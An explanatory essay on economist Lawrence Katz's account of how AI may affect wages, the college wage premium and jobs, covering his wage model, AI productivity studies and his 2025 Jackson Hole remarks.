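# Lawrence Katz on artificial intelligence, wages and the future of work

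## Katz's account of technology and wages before AI

Lawrence F. Katz is an American labor economist who studies why some workers earn so much more than others. He joined Harvard in 1986, has edited the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal in the field, since 1991, and was chief economist of the US Department of Labor for eighteen months in 1993 and 1994. *A Young Person's Guide to Lawrence F. Katz* (Autor and Deming, 2023), an admiring portrait by two of his former students, gives these dates. He wrote much of his best-known work with Claudia Goldin, his wife and Harvard colleague, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2023.

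Katz has said little in public about AI. In a July 2014 PBS interview, published as *Get a liberal arts B.A., not a business B.A*, he discussed computers and robots and the kinds of work that might withstand them. In a 2023 IMF profile, he described two ways AI could develop, one that widens pay gaps and one that narrows them. He spoke about AI at greatest length on August 22, 2025, at the Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers and economists. The Kansas City Fed, which hosts the symposium, later published a short summary. The 2023 and 2025 remarks both draw on a model of wages that Katz first estimated in the late 1980s.

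### A race between two growth rates

The college wage premium is how much more workers with a college degree earn than workers without one. In Katz's account, it depends mainly on the demand for educated workers and the supply of them. New technology tends to raise employers' demand for more-educated workers relative to less-educated ones, which economists call skill-biased technical change, while schools and colleges raise the supply of educated workers. The premium widens when demand grows faster than supply and narrows when supply grows faster. In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described this as a race, and Goldin and Katz used the image in the title of their 2008 book.

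The mathematics is short. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, starts from an economy with only two kinds of worker, skilled (S) and unskilled (U), whose labor combines into total output Q in year t:

$$Q_t = \left[\alpha_t (a_t L_{St})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha_t)(b_t L_{Ut})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here L_S and L_U are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labor, a and b measure how productive technology makes each group, and α is a technology parameter for the share of work activities that goes to skilled workers. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily employers swap one group for the other when relative wages change. For its estimates, *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) counts college graduates plus half of the people with some college as skilled, and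 everyone else as unskilled.

Now assume that employers pay each group its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of its labor brings. Divide the skilled group's marginal product by the unskilled group's, take logarithms, and the wage equation drops out:

$$\ln\frac{w_{St}}{w_{Ut}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[D_t - \ln\frac{L_{St}}{L_{Ut}}\right]$$

The left side is the log college premium, with w for wages. The last term is the log of relative supply. D is the demand index, which gathers up everything technological, and the working-paper version by Autor, Goldin and Katz spells it out:

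$$D_t = \sigma \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t} + (\sigma - 1)\ln\frac{a_t}{b_t}$$

Technology can favor graduates in two ways. It can increase their share of the work (α rises), which always raises their relative pay. It can also make them more productive compared with other workers (a/b rises), which raises their relative pay only if σ is above 1. If σ were below 1, employers would need relatively fewer graduates as graduates became more productive. Most published estimates of σ fall between 1 and 2.5, so in practice both changes raise graduates' relative pay.

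Suppose, using invented numbers, that demand for graduates grows 3 percent a year, their relative supply grows 2 percent, and σ is 1.6. The premium then rises by (3 − 2)/1.6, or about 0.6 percent a year, which adds up to roughly 13 percent over twenty years. If the two growth rates were reversed, the premium would fall by about 0.6 percent a year. A larger σ makes these changes smaller. At 2.5, the same one-point gap between demand and supply growth would move the premium by only 0.4 percent a year.

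### What the regressions found

Katz's best-known test of the model is a 1992 paper with Kevin Murphy of the University of Chicago on US wages from 1963 to 1987. Those years made a good test because the college premium moved both ways, falling in the 1970s and rising sharply after 1979. The paper drew on well over a million survey records, yet its most famous result, as Autor and Deming point out, comes from a regression on 25 data points, one per year. Katz and Murphy regressed the premium on relative supply and a straight-line time trend representing demand. With σ at 1.41, the regression fit the data well, and the implied demand for graduates stayed close to the trend. The change around 1979 came from supply, which had been growing fast and then slowed.

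On Katz's reading, pay gaps can grow without technology speeding up, because a slowdown in schooling is enough. In Autor and Deming's experience, however, many scholars cite the paper as the crucial evidence that skill-biased technical change drove the inequality of the 1980s. That view is partly right, since demand for graduates was rising, but demand had also risen in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, when inequality did not take off.

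In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2007), a draft of the book's central chapter, Goldin and Katz extended the analysis back to 1915 and forward to 2005 and estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.64. The 2020 paper with Autor extended it to 2017 and got 1.62, a very stable result for such a small model. At that value, a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers their wage premium by about 6 percent.

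The model's weak point is D, the demand term, which nobody observes. Researchers infer it from wages, supply and an estimate of σ made using smooth time trends. Attributing that demand to technology is a further step, and Autor and colleagues concede that it could partly reflect factors the model omits, such as the stronger unions and more egalitarian pay norms of the mid-century. Their main argument for technology is that employers within the same industries and firms kept shifting toward graduates even as graduates became more expensive, which is hard to explain unless those employers had more use for them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Katz cites, put more weight on so-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly.

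### Two centuries of schooling and pay

The 2020 paper's appendix gives the growth rates for each stretch of the century. The last column is the inferred one.

| Period | College wage premium | Relative supply of graduates | Implied relative demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1939–1959 | −0.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1959–1979 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1979–1999 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1999–2017 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

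*Average change per year in log points (roughly percent), rounded to one decimal, with σ = 1.62. Source: Autor and colleagues.*

Katz's account begins earlier than the table, in the nineteenth century. For that period he relies on the US military's records of the civilians it hired at forts around the country, which show clerks' pay rising relative to production workers' pay. Factories were replacing artisans' shops, and the larger businesses needed people who could keep accounts and manage. Few young Americans could get to a high school, so those who had attended one earned much more.

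The high school movement, a grassroots campaign that began around 1910, opened secondary schooling to most young people. A high school diploma then marked a worker as well educated, much as a college degree does now. Goldin and Katz estimate that the supply of high school graduates relative to dropouts grew 5.5 percent a year between 1915 and 1940. Technology was also raising the demand for educated workers, but supply grew faster, and the pay advantage of a diploma fell sharply.

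The average schooling of Americans at age 30 shows the change most clearly. Katz puts it at 7.3 years for people born in 1876 and 13.2 years for those born in 1951. That is a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade, which gave each generation about two more years of school than its parents. For people born between 1951 and 1993, the gain was only 0.27 years per decade. The slowdown reached the labor market around 1980. Katz adds that much of the later growth in college places came at community colleges, for-profit colleges and less selective public institutions with fewer resources, so even the smaller gain in years of schooling may overstate recent progress.

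Goldin and Katz calculate that the college wage premium would have fallen after 1980 if the relative supply of college workers had kept growing at its earlier pace. That supply grew 3.77 percent a year from 1960 to 1980 but only about 2 percent a year from 1980 to 2005, while the premium rose 0.9 percent a year. By the equation, the 1.77-point slowdown added about 1.1 percent a year to the premium (1.77 divided by 1.64), more than the whole increase. This assumes that demand would have grown just as fast in a country with many more graduates. The 2020 paper compares the decades after 1979 with the four before and attributes 62 percent of the premium's acceleration to slower supply growth and 38 percent to faster demand growth. Katz's 2025 slides for *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* put the split at three quarters to one quarter.

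### Where the model stops fitting

The college premium is only one part of inequality, and it accounts for a shrinking share of inequality's growth. Autor and colleagues measured its contribution with a simulation. They gave the workers of 1980 the later period's pay for each year of schooling and recalculated how spread out wages would have been, then did the reverse and averaged the two results. In Katz's 2025 update, rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. Most of the recent growth has been among college graduates, with those who hold graduate degrees and those at the very top pulling away, so a model with a single skilled group cannot show it.

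Katz uses unions and minimum wages to help explain why the college wage premium sometimes departed from what supply and demand would predict. In the 1940s the premium fell much further than the model suggests, and Goldin and Katz estimate that by 1949 it was 14 log points below the predicted level. They attribute the gap to strong industrial unions, leftover wartime wage policy and heavy demand for production workers. The premium fell below the prediction again in the late 1970s, when many union contracts tracked inflation and promised raises based on productivity growth that had already faded. Weaker unions and a falling real minimum wage then helped it rebound in the 1980s. Katz gives these institutions a key role alongside the race between education and technology, but some critics want to give them more weight. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes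 technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that slow wage growth is due to employers' power over workers and hardly at all to technology.

A more awkward mismatch between the model and the data began in the early 1990s. The table shows that implied demand growth roughly halved after 1999, even as computers and the internet spread. Autor and colleagues called this puzzling. They wrote in 2020 that rapid disruption from computers, robots and AI "is not to be found" in their estimates, though they allowed that a model with two groups of workers might miss it. Katz's 2025 slides cite Vogel (2024), who finds that adding the minimum wage to the model makes the slowdown smaller, so institutions may explain part of the puzzle.

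The model's latest problem is that it predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than Katz observes, with the largest gap after the pandemic. In Clement (2017), *Interview with Lawrence Katz*, Katz said that the premium was still growing in 2016, but his updated series shows it flat since 2015. The predicted premium keeps rising because the model assumes a steady upward trend in demand, while supply has been growing slowly. In the equation, a flat premium means that demand for graduates is still growing, but only as fast as supply, which grew about 2 percent a year in the last period of the table.

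On the slide that shows this gap, Katz lists four possible causes, each with a question mark: remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation. He does not say how much each contributes. He and Goldin had already used tight labor markets to help explain the 1940s, when employers short of workers bid up pay for the lowest-paid workers. Remote work has lasted for about 40 percent of college workers and under 10 percent of workers with only high school. Graduates might accept somewhat lower pay in exchange for it, although the slides don't spell out a mechanism. The timing counts against AI as an explanation for the whole period, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, seven years after the premium stopped rising.

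The case for AI as a cause is stronger for the years since then, and it rests on data newer than Katz's. The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026) reports a study in which the US college premium fell between 2022 and 2026 to its mid-1990s level, with AI explaining a third of the drop. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026) describes a working paper in which Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero examine wages within occupations. They find that in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, the wage return to a year of schooling has fallen by 0.55 log points since ChatGPT's release, about 7 percent of its earlier level. If these results hold up, "flat" is already out of date and AI belongs on Katz's list without its question mark, though two thirds of the fall in the premium would still need other explanations.

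Other economists saw limits in the framework well before the premium flattened. Acemoglu and Autor, in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, their review of the 2008 book, called it "a monumental achievement" but listed labor market puzzles of recent decades that it could not explain. Katz now says much the same. He still considers the race relevant, but he wants the model to account for remote work, the way occupations bundle many tasks, and the difference between conventional software, which mostly automates routine tasks, and AI, which can learn to do work that nobody has written down as rules.

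## Whose skills AI replaces

At Jackson Hole, Katz placed AI third in a sequence of technologies that each made one kind of skill less valuable and another more valuable. He was definite about which skills factories and computers had devalued, but he mostly asked questions about AI.

### Factories, computers and AI

Before factories, a clockmaker or shoemaker made the whole product and spent years learning how. Factories split the work into simple steps. This made artisans' skills less valuable and created demand for what Katz calls mass expertise, the ability to follow rules and use tools in a factory or office. A high school graduate could learn it on the job. The new demand took time to appear. Early factories mainly hired people, including children, to do repetitive work for very low pay. Autor (2024) writes in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that five decades passed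 before working-class living standards began to rise.

Computers then reduced the value of mass expertise. Conventional software needs a programmer to spell out every step, so it suits routine tasks such as recording transactions or working out prices. As those tasks became very cheap, managers, doctors, lawyers and engineers could spend less time gathering information and more time deciding what to do with it. Demand shifted toward their elite expertise. Few of the displaced clerks could move into that work, because a profession requires a degree and often years of supervised practice.

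Computers also could not take over cleaning, waiting tables or caring for the elderly, since nobody could write down rules for the dexterity and common sense these jobs require. But most adults can learn them quickly, so they pay little. The result was job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while those in the middle shrink. Katz takes the idea from a 2003 paper by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, and he presents it as a correction to the simpler view that computers help people more the more schooling they have. Polarization also shows a limit of his own wage equation, which treats a bookkeeper and a cleaner as the same kind of worker if neither went to college.

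The timing supports the view that computers were a cause. Katz was one of ten members of the committee that produced the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), which Congress requested. The report includes a finding by Acemoglu and Restrepo that between 1980 and 2016 real pay fell most among workers who had specialized in the routine tasks that machines took over. This pattern did not appear between 1950 and 1980, before computers were common in business.

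A machine-learning system, Katz explains, infers the steps of a task from examples, so no programmer has to write them out. The National Academies committee illustrates this with the task of recognizing a chair. A rule that requires legs and a back excludes some stools, and a looser rule includes tables. A system trained on enough labeled pictures can still recognize chairs, though it never produces a rule that a person could read.

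Katz gives writing emails, analyzing data and creating presentations as examples of non-routine work that AI can learn. Graduates do much of this work, which conventional software had not automated and had often made more valuable. His examples are consistent with studies that rate occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. According to the National Academies committee, these studies generally find more such tasks in high-wage occupations than in low-wage ones, though the most highly educated occupations may not have the most.

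### Two scenarios and the wage equation

Katz had already described two possible outcomes in the December 2023 IMF profile. AI might help people who already hold advanced, high-paying jobs, which could worsen inequality. Or it might "increasingly substitute for elite expertise, making it less scarce," and give a broader range of workers access to expert knowledge. That could help middle-skill workers relative to elite professionals. The profile gives no sign of which he thought more likely.

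He has not put these scenarios into his wage equation, so what follows is an inference from the model. If AI mostly helps graduates, their productivity relative to other workers, a/b, rises, and the demand index D rises too because σ is above 1. With σ at 1.62, a 10 percent gain in relative productivity raises graduates' relative pay by a little under 4 percent. If AI instead lets a paralegal or a technician do work that used to need a professional, graduates do a smaller share of the work, which lowers α and therefore D. A drop in α from 0.50 to 0.48 would lower graduates' relative pay by about 8 percent.

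AI that does professional work without a professional fits better in the supply term, as if extra graduates had joined the workforce. It too would lower the premium. So the same software could raise or lower the premium, depending on whether employers still need a graduate to use it.

Part of what Katz described would not show up in D. If a nurse with a degree takes over work from a doctor, the pay gap between them may narrow, but the model puts both in the skilled group.

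### What the productivity studies found

Katz's slides cite four studies, covering professional writing, customer support, software development and taxi driving, in which AI raised productivity and novices or less skilled workers gained most. At first sight, these findings favor the scenario in which elite expertise becomes less scarce. Katz gave a reason to expect this pattern when he took questions after his talk, transcribed in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*. He said that AI learns from what existing workers do, including the good ones, so it can bring many others up to the level already in its training data. At the time, he called it an open question whether AI would also push the frontier outward.

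The customer-support study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, fits this explanation closely. The tool, a chatbot trained on past support calls, suggested replies to agents in real time but never answered customers directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* explains that some agents got the tool before others, which let the researchers compare the two groups. The tool was not assigned at random, however.

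In the 2023 working paper, agents with the chatbot resolved 14 percent more chats per hour on average. Agents without it took about ten months to reach their highest productivity, a level that agents with it reached in three months and then passed. Customers asked for a manager less often, and fewer agents quit, particularly among the novices.

The software trials did have random assignment. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed. Microsoft offered it to about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022, and Accenture to 61 percent of 320 developers in July 2023. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers but randomized the invitation dates. The main outcome was the number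 of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. Across the three trials, using Copilot raised the weekly number by 26 percent.

That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 46 percent. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent, but by April the company had also opened Copilot to the control group. The evidence on novices is even weaker. Only Microsoft supplied data on tenure and rank, and Cui and colleagues call the larger gains for recent hires and junior staff "suggestive".

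The other two studies on Katz's list had similar results. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time that college graduates spent on professional writing tasks by about 40 percent, and the quality of the weaker writers' work improved most. In Yokohama, software that suggested routes to taxi drivers erased the expert drivers' advantage in finding their way.

There are exceptions. Cui and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Otis and colleagues in which the most productive workers gained most. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system that was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them, but the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average because they combined its predictions badly with their own judgment.

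All these tools gave suggestions to a person who still did the job. Coding agents now carry out whole tasks, so a 2022-2023 trial of autocomplete is weak evidence about them. The developer still decides what to build and checks the result. Experience probably matters more for that than for typing code, so novices' larger gains could shrink or reverse. But if agents become reliable enough that checking hardly matters, experience may lose value faster than the Copilot trials suggest.

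### Why pay may not follow output

Even if novices catch up in output, their pay may not rise. In a hypothetical call center that pays $10 a chat, a novice who resolves two chats an hour earns $20 and an expert who resolves three earns $30. AI then raises their output to 2.8 and 3.1 chats, which would earn them $28 and $31 at the old rate. But the employer can now hire people with hardly any experience, and it needs fewer workers to handle the same number of customers. If competition for the jobs pushes the rate down to $7, the novice earns $19.60 an hour and the expert $21.70, so the gap between them shrinks from $10 to $2.10, but both earn less than they did before AI.

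The effect on inequality depends on how much the occupation pays. Support agents earn less than most workers, so a pay cut for all of them would widen pay gaps across the economy, while a pay cut for all surgeons would narrow them.

London's cab drivers, who spend years memorizing the city's streets, went through something similar. Navigation apps made that knowledge available to anyone with a phone. According to research that the National Academies committee cites, the cab drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber entered the market. There are still as many cab drivers as ever.

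Automation can also raise an occupation's wages while reducing its employment. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did many routine tasks that computers could take over. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent and their employment fell 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent and their employment grew 175 percent. The accounting job became more specialized, so fewer people qualified for it, while the inventory job became easier to enter.

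In his slides, Katz cites an earlier paper by the same two economists to make the point that automation's effect on an occupation's wages depends on whether the remaining work takes more or less expertise than before. By that test, a tool that helps novices most is a bad sign for the occupation's pay, because it suggests that more people can now do the job.

The studies also compare novices with veterans in the same job, while the college wage premium in Katz's wage equation compares graduates with everyone else. The pay gap between junior and senior developers could narrow while both groups pulled further ahead of warehouse workers. And the Copilot trials lasted only two to eight months, which left little time for pay to adjust.

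### The case for middle-skill work

Autor is more hopeful than Katz, and his argument is a fuller version of Katz's scenario in which elite expertise becomes less scarce. He writes that computers made information easy to get, which made the decisions of highly educated experts more valuable. AI could reverse this by guiding workers with some relevant training, so that more of them could do work now done by doctors, lawyers and programmers. Autor calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". He excludes people with no training, pointing out that a nail gun saves a roofer time but may injure a hobbyist.

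Katz, Autor and Brynjolfsson sat on the National Academies committee, with Brynjolfsson as co-chair, and its report shares ideas and wording with their work. In the report's table of technological eras, AI substitutes for some elite expertise, "making it less scarce", the phrase Katz used in 2023. The report is a consensus document, so its conclusions are the committee's and not Katz's alone.

The committee concludes that workers should worry less about whether AI eliminates jobs overall than about what it does to the value of their expertise. It describes three scenarios that could unfold by 2040 or sooner:

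- **Further polarization.** AI takes over more middle-skill work and the first draft of professional work, and only the most capable experts are still needed to finish it. The committee is skeptical, because AI may produce many ordinary legal briefs and reports well enough without an expert.
- **The elimination of expertise.** AI outcompetes people at nearly everything, and the value of human labor falls toward zero. The committee thinks this unlikely in the near future, because physical work is hard to automate, aging countries are short of workers, and new kinds of work are likely to appear.
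- **The return of mass expertise.** Workers with solid training, but without elite credentials, use AI to do expert tasks. The committee calls this speculative but attainable.

The committee's main example of a return of mass expertise is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose, treat and prescribe. Official figures show that US employment of nurse practitioners rose from 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, and their median pay in 2021 was $123,000. The committee expects AI to supply more of the technical and procedural knowledge that such jobs require, while the worker supplies the judgment. On this view, AI helps most at middle levels of expertise, because top experts already have most of the knowledge and an untrained person who tries to insert a catheter with AI's help could do serious harm.

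Nurse practitioners are an odd example of middle-skill work because they need a master's degree. They also took on doctors' tasks before generative AI existed, and they needed new training programs and changes in medical practice rules to do so.

The committee acknowledges that the productivity studies neither confirm nor reject its view. The writers and support agents in those studies already had relevant skills, so the results could not show what AI does for people without training. The radiology experiment counts against the idea that AI complements trained judgment, although the researchers think radiologists could learn to use the system better.

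Autor and the committee also relied on a contrast between conventional software, which followed rules reliably, and language models, which handled unwritten know-how but often got facts and numbers wrong. That contrast has since weakened, because an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs can do both kinds of work. Employers therefore have less reason to keep a trained person between the AI and the finished job. This also weakens one of the committee's reasons for doubting that polarization will continue.

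## Whether new work will replace the jobs AI takes

Workers replaced by machines can move to other jobs only if some jobs still need people. At Jackson Hole, the Stanford economist Chad Jones asked Katz and the other panelists whether AI would leave any such jobs. He said he probably agreed with their fairly calm view of AI and jobs but wanted to push the pessimistic argument and hear their response, according to the Kansas City Fed's transcript.

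### Jones's question

Jones asked the panel to imagine AI improving as much over the next decade as it had over the past one. AI models could already put together slide decks, a common task in entry-level consulting. Programming might no longer offer the jobs it once did. Driverless Waymo taxis were running in San Francisco, and he thought only a shortage of vehicles kept them from taking over the market from Uber drivers.

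He then compared AI with the tractor. Someone looking at American farming in 1900 could have predicted that tractors would replace farm workers, and they did. Agriculture's share of employment fell sharply, but manufacturing was there to hire people. If AI can automate most cognitive work and robots keep getting better, Jones asked, "is there a manufacturing?"

A tractor cannot work on an assembly line, so a farmhand who took a factory job no longer competed with it. AI may be different, because it can learn new tasks too. An industry that appeared in 2035 might train AI for its work sooner than it could train people, and so grow large with few employees. Farming also declined slowly enough that many farmers' children could take up other work while their parents stayed on the land, and a change that took only ten years would not allow this.

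### Katz's reply

Katz agreed that AI would displace workers in some traditional jobs, and that autonomous vehicles could have a huge effect on the number of drivers. But he expected other jobs to grow as a result, and gave trucking as an example. With the right infrastructure, driverless trucks could eliminate long-haul driving jobs. That would make it cheaper to move goods between regions, so trade would increase. Short-haul driving seems harder for AI in the short run, so the extra trade might create more work for short-haul drivers. The extra trade could also create whole industries, for instance in foods that nobody could trade over long distances before.

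Katz thinks the worst case is so-so automation, in which AI is only a little better and cheaper than the workers it replaces, so they lose their jobs and hardly anyone else gains. If AI is far more productive, he expects it to create all sorts of new jobs and industries.

Some invented numbers for the trucking example show the difference. Suppose each shipment costs $1,000, half for the long-haul leg and half for the short-haul leg, and each leg needs one driver. Driverless trucks then cut the cost of the long-haul leg to either $450 or $50. Customers send 2 percent more shipments for every 1 percent fall in the total price.

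| | Before | So-so automation | Highly productive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a shipment | $1,000 | $950 | $550 |
| Shipments | 100 | 110 | 190 |
| Long-haul drivers | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-haul drivers | 100 | 110 | 190 |
| All drivers | 200 | 110 | 190 |

Both kinds of automation eliminate 100 long-haul jobs, but so-so automation creates 10 short-haul jobs while highly productive automation creates 90. The 90 extra shipments also require people to grow, pack and sell the goods, and those jobs could more than make up for the remaining 10 lost jobs.

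Katz's ranking of the two cases still holds if customers respond less. If shipments rise only 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, highly productive automation would leave 145 drivers in work and so-so automation 105, both well below 200. Whether AI creates more jobs than it destroys therefore depends on how much more people buy when prices fall, and Katz gave no estimate of that.

As evidence that so-so automation has already done harm, Katz cites a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo. They grouped American workers by education and demographic traits and compared how far automation had displaced each group from its tasks. By Katz's account, these differences explain how the US wage structure changed between 1980 and 2016. The automation had large effects on wages and the demand for labor but brought small productivity gains. This supports the pessimistic half of Katz's argument, but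 the hopeful half, that highly productive automation creates jobs, needs other evidence.

Katz notes in his slides that most current work is in job specialties introduced after 1940. He cites a 2024 paper by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, who found that new job titles appeared more often in occupations where inventions made workers more useful and less often where inventions automated their tasks. So even a very productive machine could bring little new work if it simply replaces people.

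Katz gave customer service and software coding as examples of work that AI was making much more productive. He said that pure information processing disappears in these fields, while customer relations and collaborative work with AI seem to expand. But the 14 percent productivity gain from the call-center chatbot is closer to so-so automation than to the revolution he described. Coding agents that finish whole tasks are a better example of that revolution.

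### If AI can do the new tasks too

Katz's reply holds if AI makes some tasks much cheaper and leaves people the tasks around them. Jones was asking about a future in which AI can do most of those surrounding tasks too. In the trucking example, driverless vans would eliminate the 190 short-haul jobs, and cheaper freight would only add more driverless vans. The country would be richer, but it would not need more drivers. Katz's wording is consistent with this, since he said only that short-haul driving was harder for AI "in the short run".

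Other economists expect rapid progress to be worse for jobs than slow progress, which is hard to reconcile with Katz's ranking. Economists surveyed in 2026 considered rapid AI progress unlikely but plausible, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. If it happened, they expected faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs.

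Laura Veldkamp, another member of the panel, replied to Jones that people would keep some work even if AI could do all of it better, because there is not enough electricity for AI to do every job. She argued that comparative advantage would leave people the work where using AI would cost too much. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either $500 worth of drug research or $20 worth of bookkeeping. While computing is scarce, its owner will use it for research and leave the bookkeeping to a person.

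This gives people work but does not guarantee them decent pay. If computing became cheap enough for AI to do an hour of bookkeeping for $3, no employer would pay a person much more than that for the same work. Veldkamp's own example of a future low-skill job is not a very reassuring replacement for manufacturing work. It was a "data producer", who would earn a wage by letting a firm track their keystrokes or eye movements.

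The record so far fits Katz's view better. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. As Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts, US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is aging. Besides finding abnormalities on scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the results and sign the report. Jones was worried about systems that could do nearly all of this job, and the AI products of the past decade did only parts of it.

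Katz had also left open whether AI would get beyond what is in its training data. In mathematics, the proofs AI produced in 2026 show that it can. In one early case, which Susskind (2026) includes in a reading list, OpenAI announced on May 20 that a model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. No one had a disproof for the model to copy. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and a model can use those checks to practice. There is no such test for a nursing plan or a sales strategy. Still, the result makes it riskier to assume that only people will ever extend the frontier of knowledge.

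Katz said that AI could cause tremendous displacement, but that over the long run it also had a tremendous ability to create new kinds of work and commerce. He did not know what the net effect would be, calling the question "still open", and he did not claim to have refuted Jones.

### The artisan economy

In his 2014 PBS interview, Katz had given a more specific account of where new middle-class jobs might come from. He said that factories had once replaced artisans, and that information technology was now replacing the production workers and mid-level managers of the factory age. A company needs fewer middle managers when a computer can monitor the staff directly.

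Katz hoped that technology might also bring back something like the artisan work it had once destroyed. The colonial silversmith Paul Revere, for instance, could adapt a piece to the customer. Katz used "artisan" to mean anyone, in any trade, whose work depends on personal skill and flair. A carpenter could use new tools to design cabinets around one family's habits. Someone with community college training could start a distinctive catering business. A home health aide could learn to work with dementia patients in a way that gave them and their families some dignity, whereas a worse-run service would pay the minimum wage for something close to babysitting.

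In one respect, this answers Jones better than the trucking example does. Some customers want a person to do the work, and may still want one even if a machine could do it. But Katz did not rely on this. When his interviewer suggested that people might do better with a human with some empathy, he brought up *Her*, a film about an extraordinarily empathic computer program.

He then guessed that in "maybe 20, 30 years", or between 2034 and 2044, computers would be telling physical therapists and contractors what to do. Until then, he suspected, computers would mostly enhance a worker's flair rather than substitute for it. This has come sooner in some office work, where the call-center chatbot was already suggesting what agents should write. But such software need not threaten workers, since Katz's more hopeful 2023 scenario depends on software that guides people through difficult work.

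Some of Katz's examples have held up better than others. One was designing an app, which coding agents can now do from a customer's description. Care for the elderly has held up better because it requires physical work and patience, but Katz thought it would pay well only if Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, reimbursed the skill involved. The carpenter in another example sold a custom cabinet to a highly paid professional, and if AI cuts professionals' incomes, some artisans will lose their best customers.

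Katz described the artisan economy as one possibility, but not enough by itself. Asked for the dark scenario, he described a continuation of the previous few decades, with wealth concentrating at the very top, a modest group of highly educated people serving the wealthy, and everyone else competing for the lowest wages or living on public benefits. When the interviewer then asked whether he worried that the problem might be intractable, he said, "I always worry," and described an alternative in which a small group of people owns the robots.

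That second scenario bears on his exchange with Jones eleven years later. The robots in it may be extremely productive, but people who live by their wages are harmed because they don't own the robots and have no claim on what the robots make. Katz's 2025 statement that so-so automation is the worst case leaves this out. If AI could do nearly all work, the outcome he worried about in 2014 would be more relevant than so-so automation.

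### Employment since ChatGPT

Katz's 2025 slides list three early studies of AI's effect on jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found little impact so far on wages or hours in Denmark. Johnston and Makridis found that ChatGPT's release modestly raised wages and employment in sectors where AI was more likely to assist workers, but had negative effects in sectors where AI was more likely to replace them. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used several measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI and found no effect on employment or unemployment.

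Newer data are broadly similar. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, extended Eckhardt and Goldschlag's analysis into 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A 2026 review from Brookings, a Washington research institution, found that the mix of occupations was changing about as fast as it had in the early years of commercial computers and of the internet. Fewer than one in five firms were using AI, so large effects would have been surprising.

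These studies can provide little evidence about Katz's main argument because they sort today's occupations by exposure to AI and track what happens to them. As Brookings points out, AI might create entirely new occupations, which this method would miss.

The evidence is more worrying for young workers. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors used records from ADP, the largest US payroll provider, to follow employment by age and occupation. Gaines (2026) reports in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* that they estimate a 16 percent relative decline in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development. Brynjolfsson thinks this is because AI has learned what textbooks and documents contain, which is also most of what new graduates know, while older workers have experience that nobody has written down.

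His team has since updated the figures with records covering 4.6 million workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going away’* that in the year to April 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell 3.8 percent in highly exposed occupations and grew 2 percent in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, it fell 0.2 percent in the first group and grew 0.1 percent in the second, so the decline among young workers hardly shows in the totals. Employment also fell 1.7 percent among people aged 31 to 34, which fits Brynjolfsson's explanation less well because they are no longer beginners.

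David Deming, a Harvard economist and former student of Katz, suspects that remote work, rather than AI, is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. He told Gaines that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Training beginners remotely is hard, and a company that hires remotely can choose from experienced people all over the country. The New York Fed also found that remote work explained more of the rise in unemployment among young graduates than AI did. Their unemployment rate was 5.7 percent in June 2026, compared with 4.1 percent for all workers. Katz's slides had already listed mentoring younger workers as a problem with remote work.

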